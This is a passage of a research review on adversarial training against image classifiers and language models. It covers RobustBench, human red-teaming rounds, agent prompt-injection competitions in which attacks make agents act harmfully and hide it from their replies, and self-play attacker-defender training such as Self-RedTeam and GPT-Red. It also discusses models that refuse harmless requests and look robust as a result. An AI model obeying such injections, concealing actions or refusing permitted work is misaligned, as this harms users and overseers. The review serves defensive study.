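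Gradient masking can make an attack fail even though changes to the image that fool the classifier still exist, so the defence scores as well as a robust one. Carlini and Wagner found that even an attack built for a specific defence could make that defence look much stronger than it was if the attack optimised the obvious objective instead of a better one.

Developers also tend to adjust a defence until the attacks they have stop working, so those attacks in effect become training opponents. A real attacker can study the finished defence and look for other attacks that work.

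These defences failed because each covered only the attacks its developers had tried. The failures were not cycling, since most of the defences were separate inventions rather than successive versions of one learner, and few brought back a weakness that an earlier version had fixed.

### A benchmark on which gains accumulated

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, only some of which use the network's gradients. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The best entry comes from a 2024 copy of the leaderboard that Nicholas Carlini includes as sample data in *Initial Query*, and the rest come from a late-2020 copy.

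| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues (published at ICLR 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues (2020) | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Best without extra data, 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Best with extra data, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best in the 2024 copy (published in 2023) | 93.27% | 71.07% |

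The best accuracy under attack rose by 27 percentage points in about five years, and accuracy on unaltered images rose too. This counts as accumulated progress within the benchmark's limits, because AutoAttack searches for new image alterations against each network instead of reusing old ones. Its score is therefore closer to a measure of exploitability than to a win rate against familiar opponents.

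The gains probably added up mainly because the threat stayed the same. An attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8, and can't invent a new kind of move the way KataGo's attackers did when they found larger rings. A network can become more robust within this limit without opening a new weakness for later attackers to exploit there. Gradients also make the attacker's search unusually easy, so both training and testing can come fairly close to the worst case.

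AutoAttack, a strong common test, also exposed false gains. Of the 45 defences in the 2020 copy, four scored below 2%, including some published at major conferences. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, close to the 45.8% reported in their paper. Later developers therefore had a sound method to build on and could tell whether their changes improved it.

Much of the gain came from data and computation. Rice and colleagues used essentially the same training method as Mądry and colleagues but scored 9 points higher with a network twice as wide and a better stopping point. The two best 2020 results in the table used the same network design, and the one with extra data scored almost 9 points higher. The best network in the 2024 copy was trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's own training set. These results match the finding that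 extra data was the only remedy for robust overfitting that worked better than stopping training early.

Even the best of these networks is far from secure. It classifies 93% of unaltered images correctly but only 71% under attack, so an attacker can turn a correct answer into a mistake on about 22 of every 100 images. The images are tiny, and there are only ten possible labels.

The score also leaves out rotations, stickers, changes of lighting and alterations larger than 8/255, and a network can be robust to small pixel changes but fail on all of these. Mądry and colleagues found that their network for handwritten digits lost accuracy sharply once ε was slightly larger than in training, though it was fairly robust when the size of a change was measured in a different way. RobustBench has a separate ranking for that second measure.

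Because AutoAttack is a fixed test, a defence could also learn to stop it without becoming more robust, much as the catastrophically overfitted networks stopped the one-step attack. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit attacks designed for specific defences and flags entries whose scores look unreliable. In the 2024 copy of the leaderboard, neither of the top two entries had a flag, and no submitted attack had lowered their scores.

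### How selection shapes both records

Some of the re-tests are better evidence than others of how often defences fail, because they chose their defences differently. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed detectors, whether or not they looked weak, and the 2018 re-test took its nine defences from a single conference. These samples give a reasonable estimate of how often a published defence failed at the time, at least for the kinds of defence they covered. Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 to illustrate different lessons, and the 12 language-model defences were chosen to cover a range of techniques. Those results show that many kinds of defence can fail, but they are less useful for estimating how often defences fail. People who try to break a defence and fail are also less likely to publish, which makes defences look weaker than they are.

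Selection among the defences themselves has the opposite effect. A paper that claims high robustness is easier to publish, and testing with a weak attack is one way to get a high number. Papers with striking claims are therefore more likely than average to contain a bad test. There is a hint of this in the 2020 leaderboard, where six defences without extra data kept more than 90% accuracy on unaltered images, well above the roughly 85% typical of the sound ones. None of the six scored above 37% under AutoAttack, and three scored below 2%.

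RobustBench has its own selection effect because it accepts only networks that its standard attacks can assess properly, which excludes many of the designs that the re-testers broke. Of the 45 defences in the 2020 copy, 34 scored above 40%, a far better record than the re-tests would suggest, but most of them were variants of adversarial training, which had already survived the 2018 re-test. Developers also choose which of their networks to submit, and every entry is tested on the same 10,000 images. The gap between first and second place in the 2024 copy was 0.38 points, or 38 images. Luck and selection could explain a gap that small, but not a rise of 27 points.

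## Repeated rounds of human attack and repair

An attacker who may only change pixel values slightly leaves the correct label as it was, so a program can both make the attack and check that it worked. Text is harder, because an attacker can write anything and often only a person can judge whether the model got it wrong. Researchers have therefore paid people to attack language models, in rounds like these:

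1. People write inputs that they expect the current model to get wrong, and see at once whether it does.
2. Other people check the correct answers and discard ambiguous inputs.
3. The researchers retrain the model on everything collected so far.
4. The retrained model becomes the next target.

Emily Dinan and colleagues used this procedure on a classifier for offensive messages in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019). Over successive rounds, people found the retrained classifiers harder to fool than ones trained on ordinary data. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Yixin Nie and colleagues ran three rounds on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Training on data from more rounds improved a model's results on adversarial examples. Both results are possible even if the attacks covered only a narrow range of the models' weaknesses.

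### One round against a fixed model

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment comparing adversarial and ordinary data. Paid workers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions, and marked each answer in the text. One group earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model BERT, another for each that fooled the model ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model involved. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions on the same 10,000 passages.

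The team then trained new models on samples of equal size. The table shows how often a third model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample from the people trying to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial set, written against BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
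| DROP (also adversarial) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests but usually worsened them on other tests. When the team trained BERT instead of RoBERTa, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on adversarial ones on nine of twelve outside test sets, by more than ten points on six of them. The gap was often smaller when the team added the new questions to an existing training set.

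The bonus probably made the questions less varied. Of the 1,130 ordinary questions held back for testing, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 in the random sample from people trying to fool BERT and 50 among the questions that succeeded. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers noticed BERT was good at dates and moved on to other subjects. This resembles mode collapse in a trained attacker. Keeping only the successful questions made the data even less varied, which may be why models trained on the random sample were usually better.

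### Twenty rounds against a changing model

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether more rounds would help. To make 20 rounds affordable, they reduced natural language inference to statements about just ten paragraphs from old books. They collected 550 statements per round by each of three methods, with different workers for each:

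- In the dynamic method, workers earned a bonus for fooling a model that the team retrained after every round.
- In the static method, the bonus was the same but the target never changed.
- In the ordinary method, workers wrote without a model.

After other workers checked the labels, each method had about 7,000 statements. Three members of the team and five other researchers wrote the test set of about 1,000 statements without a model.

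Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but its accuracy then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies a score of about 79% for that model. The static method scored between the two, and all the differences were statistically significant. People averaged 93.2%.

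Workers also fooled the retrained model less and less often. The experts' statements show that the model had improved more generally, which the decline alone would not establish.

The benefit was partly specific to the model that the workers attacked. The team also trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data. ALBERT scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with static data and 85.8% with dynamic data. The order was the same, but ALBERT made only 16% fewer errors with dynamic data than with ordinary data. Dynamic statements also cost about twice as much to collect.

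The number of rounds explains part of the difference between the two studies. Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, and ordinary data was also ahead in the early rounds of Wallace and colleagues' experiment. But retraining the target can't be the whole explanation, because the static method also eventually overtook ordinary data. The number of attacks per paragraph may matter more. Wallace and colleagues had about 700 statements per paragraph, while the sample of questions that fooled BERT had about three per passage. Hundreds of attacks on one paragraph can cover most of the mistakes a model could make about it, even if each attacker has only a few ideas.

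The tests also differed. Wallace and colleagues mainly tested new statements about the same ten paragraphs. On two outside test sets, models trained by all three methods did about as well as each other and as the starting model. Twenty rounds of attack therefore improved performance on familiar material, but not clearly on anything else. Running as many rounds on thousands of paragraphs might change that, but it would be expensive.

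### Adversarial questions as a test

Some researchers also use adversarial questions to measure models, and *Adversarial NLI* set aside a new test set after each round. Samuel Bowman and George Dahl questioned adversarial data collection in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), which Wallace and colleagues cite for the concern that writers may concentrate on a narrow set of unusual examples that happen to be difficult for models.

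A test built this way can also measure the quirks of one model. Kaushik and colleagues trained ELECTRA, BERT and RoBERTa on the same 23,100 questions, and all three scored between 73% and 75% on ordinary questions from the same source. On questions selected for having fooled ELECTRA, BERT scored 23.3%, RoBERTa 49.2% and ELECTRA 0%. The selection guaranteed ELECTRA's score, so its last place is not evidence about its general ability.

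Designers of dynamic benchmarks try to solve this by changing the target. Three members of Wallace's team had helped design Dynabench, a platform for such benchmarks, and the team argues that many rounds against improving models can cover most of a task. Their data give this some support. In samples of equal size, dynamic statements contained 25,600 different word pairs, compared with 23,300 for ordinary ones, and were less similar to one another. Consistent with the concern about a fixed target, static statements were slightly more similar to one another than ordinary ones, although they also contained more word pairs.

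This answers the objection better for training data than for tests. If the questions change with every round, a score of 60% in one round isn't comparable to 60% in the next. Wallace and colleagues could measure progress over 20 rounds because they used a fixed test that nobody had written to fool a model.

### How long an attack takes

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a system that would avoid even rare failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), they measured how long attackers needed to find one. A language model wrote the next sentence of a story, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character came to harm.

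The original classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples. The team then ran three rounds of attack and retraining. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased earlier attacks to produce another 12,514, and contractors wrote 4,904 more with an editing tool designed to help them find attacks faster.

| | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
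| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Harmful sentences missed in an ordinary sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The ordinary sample shows no progress because the original classifier already missed less than 0.1% of harmful sentences. It missed so few partly because the team had set it so strictly that it also blocked about a quarter of harmless ones. Halving the failure rate through retraining would have reduced the expected number of misses from two to one, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

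An attack success rate can fail to show the same progress if attackers have plenty of time. Suppose they find failures at a steady rate, averaging one every 13 minutes before the repairs and one every 26 minutes after. The repairs lower the chance of finding at least one failure in half an hour from 90% to 68%. Over an eight-hour day, that chance is practically 100% both before and after the repairs, although the expected number of failures falls from 37 to 18.

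Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on attacks that people had written against the others. Later classifiers caught more of the attacks aimed at earlier ones, while attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors. KataGo's nine rounds of repair produced a similar pattern. This pattern suggests that the remaining failures had been there from the start and that retraining had introduced few new ones, so there was no sign of cycling.

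Time to failure depends on the attackers as well as the classifier. With the tool, people broke the final classifier in 26 minutes, only six minutes longer than they had needed for the original without it, so the tool offset most of the gain from three rounds of training. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they also found more blatant failures than their contractors had.

### Public competitions

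Competitions attract far more attackers than a research team can hire. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes one in which 2,800 people wrote 600,000 prompts. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes another, held at a conference, in which teams built defences and then attacked each other's. That competition produced more than 137,000 conversations.

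Two later competitions, both run by Gray Swan AI, targeted agents, which are language models that can act through software. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which included both direct attacks in conversation and indirect prompt injection through material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which used only indirect attacks. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

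| | First competition (March–April 2025) | Second competition (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |

About one attempt in 30 succeeded in each competition. This similarity is weak evidence of whether models improved, because the competitions used different scenarios, models and definitions of success.

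In the first competition, Zou and colleagues found little or no correlation between a model's release date and how often attacks on it succeeded. Claude models were the most robust, but attackers repeatedly beat every model in every scenario.

In the second competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker needed about 200 attempts per success against the most robust model and about 12 against the least robust. More capable models resisted attacks slightly better on average, but with only 13 models the difference could easily be due to chance. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more.

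Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, whereas in the first competition they beat every model in every scenario. Fewer attempts may explain at least part of this difference. Attackers made about 320 attempts per scenario against Opus, compared with an average of about 1,900 for each model and scenario in the first competition.

A more direct comparison comes from replaying 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model and two additional ones. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The older model was at a disadvantage because the collection included up to nine attacks per scenario chosen for having beaten it. But without those attacks, which number at most 369, the rest would still have worked on it at least 36% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro therefore resisted these attacks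 better, but nobody in the competition had searched for new attacks against it, and a search of that kind beat KataGo's repaired version.

The replays also suggest that the models can be roughly ranked by robustness. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded against Opus. We would expect more even success rates if each model resisted the attacks that worked on the others. Developers may therefore be able to make a model more robust to strong attacks without making it vulnerable to weaker ones.

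These competitions don't show whether repairs accumulate, because nobody retrained the models between waves and tested them again. Later rounds could show this, since Dziemian and colleagues gave developers the attacks on their own models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the second competition up to August 2026. The organisers planned to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, so a lower attack success rate could mean better models, harder scenarios or weaker attackers. Keeping a few old models and scenarios in every round would help separate these explanations. Each round also takes weeks of human effort, which is a reason to automate the attacker, as in *GPT-Red* (2026).

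## Attacker and defender language models trained against each other

Once a language model writes the attacks, developers can repeat the cycle of attack and repair hundreds of times in one training run:

1. An attacker model receives a goal and writes an input meant to achieve it.
2. A defender model answers.
3. A judge, usually a third language model, scores the result.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely in the attacker, the defender or both, and the loop starts again.

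Some of the attacks are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make the model break its rules, and others are prompt injections, which contain instructions from someone with no authority to give them.

Several of the systems below use an update rule called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and the rule compares each attack's reward r with the group's mean r̄ and standard deviation σ:

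A = (r − r̄) / σ

Training makes an attack more likely in future if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. The table shows the values of A for a group of 16 attacks, where a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0.

| Successes out of 16 | A for each success | A for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

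When every attack fails or every attack succeeds, A is zero throughout and the attacker learns nothing, a failure known as disengagement. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, came close to disengagement when they started both models without prior training in their roles. The defender dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones, so they trained the attacker alone first.

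This reward is also the same for a successful attack whether it is new or a close copy of the last hundred.

### The guarantee behind Self-RedTeam

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. In an idealised version of the game, a judge gives each exchange a score between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. Harmful answers score below zero, and a plain refusal scores exactly zero because it is safe but unhelpful. Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender's answer to any prompt scores at least zero.

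A defender that refused everything would score zero against any attacker. At equilibrium the defender can't gain by switching to that strategy, so it must already score at least zero. If the defender's average score on some prompt were negative, the attacker could push the defender's score below zero by sending that prompt every time. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching either, so no such prompt exists.

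If the defender samples its answers at random, this argument limits only its average score on each prompt. On a prompt that the attacker never sends, the defender could give a harmful answer scoring −1 one time in ten and a useful answer scoring 0.5 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.35. If the attacker can keep the defender's average score at zero with other prompts, it gains nothing by switching to this one, so the defender can still give occasional harmful answers at equilibrium.

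**Training has to reach an equilibrium.** None of the convergence theorems covers neural networks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. An approximate equilibrium would still give a weaker guarantee. If neither side could gain more than ε by changing strategy, then by the same two steps, the average score on every prompt is at least −2ε. With ε = 0.05, the limit is −0.1, which still allows a harmful answer scoring −1 one time in ten if the defender refuses otherwise. But nobody knows ε for a trained model, because a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on it. The definition of an equilibrium also requires that each player can change strategy independently, which Self-RedTeam's two players can't do because they share one set of weights.

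**The judge has to be right.** "Safe" in the theorem means the judge's score is at least zero. If the judge overlooks some kind of harm, the attacker isn't rewarded for causing it and the defender isn't penalized for allowing it, so both can ignore it at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues used a classifier called WildGuard as the judge. When they trained with a newer classifier instead, 8 of 11 safety measures improved, and the defender also did better in tests scored by other judges. These results make it unlikely that the gains only reflect WildGuard's quirks, but they don't show that the judge is right about every input, which the guarantee requires.

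**The proof assumes the attacker can switch to any prompt.** In practice, the attacker is a model of 3 to 14 billion parameters that rewrites a given request, and training penalises it for drifting far from its original behaviour. It may never find some of the prompts that would beat the defender. Because both players are the same network, they may also share blind spots, as Tseng and colleagues suspected of KataGo. The theorem also doesn't cover longer conversations, since each game consists of one prompt and one answer.

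The training rewards also differ from those in the theorem. The defender gains h for a harmless answer and loses h for a harmful one. It gains f for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses f for doing the opposite.

| Prompt | Defender refuses | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | h + f | h − f | −h − f |
| Benign | h − f | h + f | −h + f |

If h is larger than f, harmless responses always score above zero and harmful ones below, so the two-step argument still works. If f is larger, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labels benign scores above zero. The attacker also earns a bonus for preserving the intent of the original request. This bonus discourages some prompts that would beat the defender, and it means the game is no longer strictly zero-sum.

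### What Self-RedTeam achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five openly available models using 26,000 requests, half harmful and half benign. The table shows attack success rates for two of the models, both from the Qwen2.5 family. WildJailbreak and HarmBench are fixed collections of attacks. The other three tests search for new attacks on each model, and one of them, X-Teaming, spreads its attacks over several turns of conversation.

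| Test | 7B, before | 7B, after | 14B, before | 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 48.9% | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench (adversarial prompts) | 27.8% | 16.1% | 13.1% | 6.4% |
| PAIR | 30.5% | 18.5% | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 55.5% | 33.6% | 17.0% | 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 88% | 80% | 76% | 66% |

Every attack success rate fell, including those for attacks from outside the training loop, so the defenders made progress. But they are clearly not at the equilibrium that the theorem describes. PAIR and AutoDAN attack with single prompts, as in the game, and still succeed against the larger model about one time in ten. The defenders improved least against X-Teaming, which uses multi-turn conversations that the theorem doesn't cover.

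Training against a changing attacker worked better than training against a fixed set of attacks. On WildJailbreak, a 14B defender trained on fixed attacks ended at 50.5%, compared with 37.2% for self-play (lower is better). On HarmBench the rates were 8.4% and 6.4%, and on a third collection of attacks there was no real difference. The defender trained on fixed attacks quickly reached a near-perfect score against them during training, but that score overstated its robustness, much as it did for image classifiers trained against a weak attack.

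The attackers also differed in how varied their tactics were. A classifier sorted their attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no tactic for more than 30%. By a measure that counts common tactics more heavily than rare ones, the self-play attacker used the equivalent of 4.6 tactics and the other attacker used 1.9.

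### Many defenders at once

OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, from July 2026, reports the same kind of training on a much larger scale. Its attacker, also called GPT-Red, started from the company's GPT-5.5 model. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. Most of the tasks were prompt injections. The attacker could change only a small part of what the defender read, such as one search result, and it could try out attacks on the defender before submitting one. Automatic checks gave zero reward to attacks that broke these limits.

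To study how the two sides develop, the team ran smaller experiments on direct prompt injections, in which the attack comes in a chat message. The attacker was an internal model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models. The attack success rate rose and dipped repeatedly as the attacker found new strategies and the defender learned to block them. Cycling could produce the same curve, so the team ran two further tests:

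- They played saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better against every version of the defender, both earlier and later. An attacker that was cycling or forgetting would have lost ground against some of them.
- They measured the defender on held-out tests. Its robustness rose roughly steadily, and it improved faster and ended higher than defenders trained against attackers that didn't learn.

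These results are good evidence that progress accumulated on both sides, though they come from one kind of task and not from the full-scale run.

In preliminary experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the defender didn't learn, the attacker did well against it but worse against others. The team therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would work on all of them. In one early run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

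OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which had not been one of its opponents in self-play. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and also on data sets and types of task left out of its robustness training. GPT-5.6 withstood more than 50% of the attacks in each test, and up to 89%. In another held-out test, GPT-Red looked for new attacks in scenarios from the human competition of late 2025. It succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, less often than against any earlier model tested. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from that competition, after the team corrected one grading error.

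The 4% figure comes from attacks by GPT-Red, which also supplied the training data. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, so this test is harder than replaying old attacks but easier than facing an attacker trained specifically to beat GPT-5.6. The repaired KataGo, for example, lost to its original attacker only after that attacker trained against it. The developer measured all of these figures on its own product, and the paper describes robustness as "far from solved".

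### Attackers that repeat themselves

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft trained separate attacker and defender models with GRPO, in a system they call AdvGRPO. The models took turns, each training for ten steps while the other was frozen. The defender was the same 7B model that Liu and colleagues had used.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
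| Trained against a 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% |
| Trained against a 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |

The larger attacker produced a safer defender. Starting with an attacker that already had some skill may also have helped. Without the stage that gave it that skill, average attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, but the results varied so much across the three runs that the difference could be due to chance.

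The attacker, however, gradually settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to keep its wording from becoming too predictable. One increased diversity slightly but was difficult to tune, and the other kept the wording varied but didn't change the attacker's main strategy. The researchers suggest that the narrow range of attacks may explain why the defender improved least on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks written in a different style from the attacker's.

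An attacker may become more successful without providing better training data. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this for prompt injection in *PIPETTE*. Their red-teaming programs attacked a frozen model on 560 tasks, and they then trained the model on the successful attacks. This was a single round of attack and repair, not co-training. They tested the repaired models on 40 new tasks with three kinds of unseen attack, and reported the success rate of whichever attack did best.

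The table compares two existing red-teaming programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, with the team's own, PIPETTE-Red. The team repaired the models either by reinforcement learning or by supervised training, which teaches a model to copy examples of good behaviour.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: training tasks with a successful attack | 33.39% | 68.75% | 70.54% |
| Strongest unseen attack after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
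| Strongest unseen attack after supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B: training tasks with a successful attack | 25.18% | 27.32% | 41.07% |
| Strongest unseen attack after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Strongest unseen attack after supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke twice as many of Qwen3-4B's training tasks as RL-Hammer did, but after reinforcement learning its defender was much weaker, failing on 47.5% of test tasks against 27.5% for RL-Hammer's. PISmith's defender was also weaker in both Llama-8B comparisons. But there were only 40 test tasks, so the large gap is 19 tasks against 11, which chance could explain, and the other three gaps are only one or two tasks. The results support the modest conclusion that more successful attacks don't reliably produce a better defender. They don't show that more successful attacks make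 the defender worse, since PIPETTE-Red had both the highest success in training and the strongest defenders.

He and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. They had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack and collected the descriptions in a catalogue. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how fully the catalogue explained attacks from outside the training data. This rating should rise if a program keeps finding useful strategies. RL-Hammer's levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-8B, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first two checks. Both programs encourage variety, but they measure it by wording or overall similarity, so an attacker can count as varied by rephrasing the same idea.

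PIPETTE-Red instead adds a reward for new strategies:

coverage reward = success × (1 − E)

Here success is 1 or 0, and E rates how well the existing catalogue explains the attack. A working attack with E = 0.9 earns an extra 0.1, one with E = 0.2 earns 0.8, and a failed attack earns nothing however original it is. The catalogue keeps old strategies so that the attacker can't collect the reward repeatedly by cycling through them. With this reward, the catalogue's rating on outside attacks reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama-8B.

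PIPETTE-Red was trained to improve a very similar rating, so its high scores on this measure are less convincing evidence than the defenders it produced. He and colleagues also note that the three sets of attacks differ in size and in how the programs sampled them, so variety may not be the only reason the defenders were stronger.

### Where the narrowing starts

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause of the drop in diversity by changing one part of the training loop at a time. In each of 24 iterations, an attacker wrote 16 jailbreak attempts for each of 96 harmful requests and learned by GRPO, rewarded only for success. The first run used a defender that trained after every second iteration, the second used a frozen defender, and the third used a learning defender but halved the attacker's learning rate.

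To measure diversity, Tava turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request. The table gives this distance as a fraction of its value before training, along with the share of attacks that succeeded against the original, untrained defender.

| Run | Diversity, iteration 12 | Diversity, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 |
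|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender also trains | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50.0% | 83.7% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61.1% | 67.3% |
| Defender trains, attacker learns at half speed | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16.3% | 53.4% |

At iteration 12, the attacker facing a frozen defender had lost half of its diversity, while the co-trained attacker had lost about a tenth. An attacker can therefore lose diversity even without a defender that blocks one strategy after another. By iteration 24, the two attackers were almost equally diverse, so co-training appears to have delayed the loss without preventing it.

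Tava thinks the most likely cause is that attacks were rewarded only for succeeding. Some kinds of attack work slightly more often than others, so GRPO makes them more common, and they then produce an even larger share of the successes. In iterations 7 to 12 of the co-trained run, attacks with the most common four-word opening succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. At those rates, if each group's share of the next batch were proportional to its successes in the current one, a style that started at 10% of attacks would reach 59% after five iterations and 95% after ten. In the actual run, the most common opening made up 7–16% of attacks in iterations 7 to 11 and 83–88% in iterations 21 to 24.

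A learning defender could interrupt this process by making the most popular attack fail more often, but the defender in these runs learned too little to do so. Each of its updates took only about 12 steps, and attacks resembling earlier successes kept the same advantage after an update. More defender training might delay the narrowing for longer or prevent it.

Other explanations fit the drop in attack diversity less well. The attacker learned from a random selection of its attacks in each iteration, but these were as varied as the full set. Very large updates weren't necessary for the drop, since the slower attacker's attacks became less varied without them. Attacks also became longer during training, which accounts for part of the measured drop. After adjusting for length, diversity at iteration 24 was 0.68 with a learning defender and 0.57 with a frozen one.

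These results come from one random seed for each version of the experiment. The first two runs had identical settings until the defender's first update, which came after iteration 2, but their diversity already differed by 0.16 by then. Three earlier co-training runs had diversity of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12, so 0.891 is the highest of four results. Using the average of all four, 0.76, reduces the gap with the frozen-defender run from 0.40 to 0.27. The frozen-defender run also began with two exceptionally large updates, which may have made its diversity narrow earlier.

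Tava also didn't change the reward, which would test the explanation directly. He et al. did change it, and their attacker covered more strategies, which is consistent with the explanation. But their attacker faced a frozen defender, so it remains unclear how much a coverage reward would help when the attacker and defender are trained together.

### When refusal looks like robustness

Liu and colleagues tested a defence that made an 8B Llama model refuse almost every request. It stopped nearly all harmful answers, but it also cut the share of harmless questions that the model answered on XSTest from 92.4% to 0.4%. XSTest includes harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

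Refusal is a worse response to a prompt injection than to a jailbreak, because the user has done nothing wrong. If the model stops work whenever a web page looks suspicious, the user's task doesn't get done. When He and colleagues trained the Llama-8B model on RL-Hammer's attacks by the supervised method, the strongest unseen attack succeeded only 15% of the time, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 40% to 15%. The model may have resisted some attacks only because it no longer got far enough to carry them out.

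Each study discourages this in training and checks for it in some way:

| Study | Safeguard in training | Usefulness before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Half the requests are benign, and refusing them costs reward | XSTest questions answered by the 7B Qwen model: 94.8%, then 96.0% |
| AdvGRPO | A separate reward for helpful answers to benign requests | XSTest: 95.6%, then 93.6% with the 14B attacker |
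| PIPETTE (full method) | A main reward only for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection | Ordinary tasks completed by Qwen3-4B: 61.9%, then 64.9% |
| Tava | Benign examples in the defender's training | At most one more refusal among 56 benign requests |

OpenAI likewise rewarded its defenders for resisting an attack and finishing the original task, and it tests its models for excessive refusal. But the success rate of under 4% measures only whether attacks worked.

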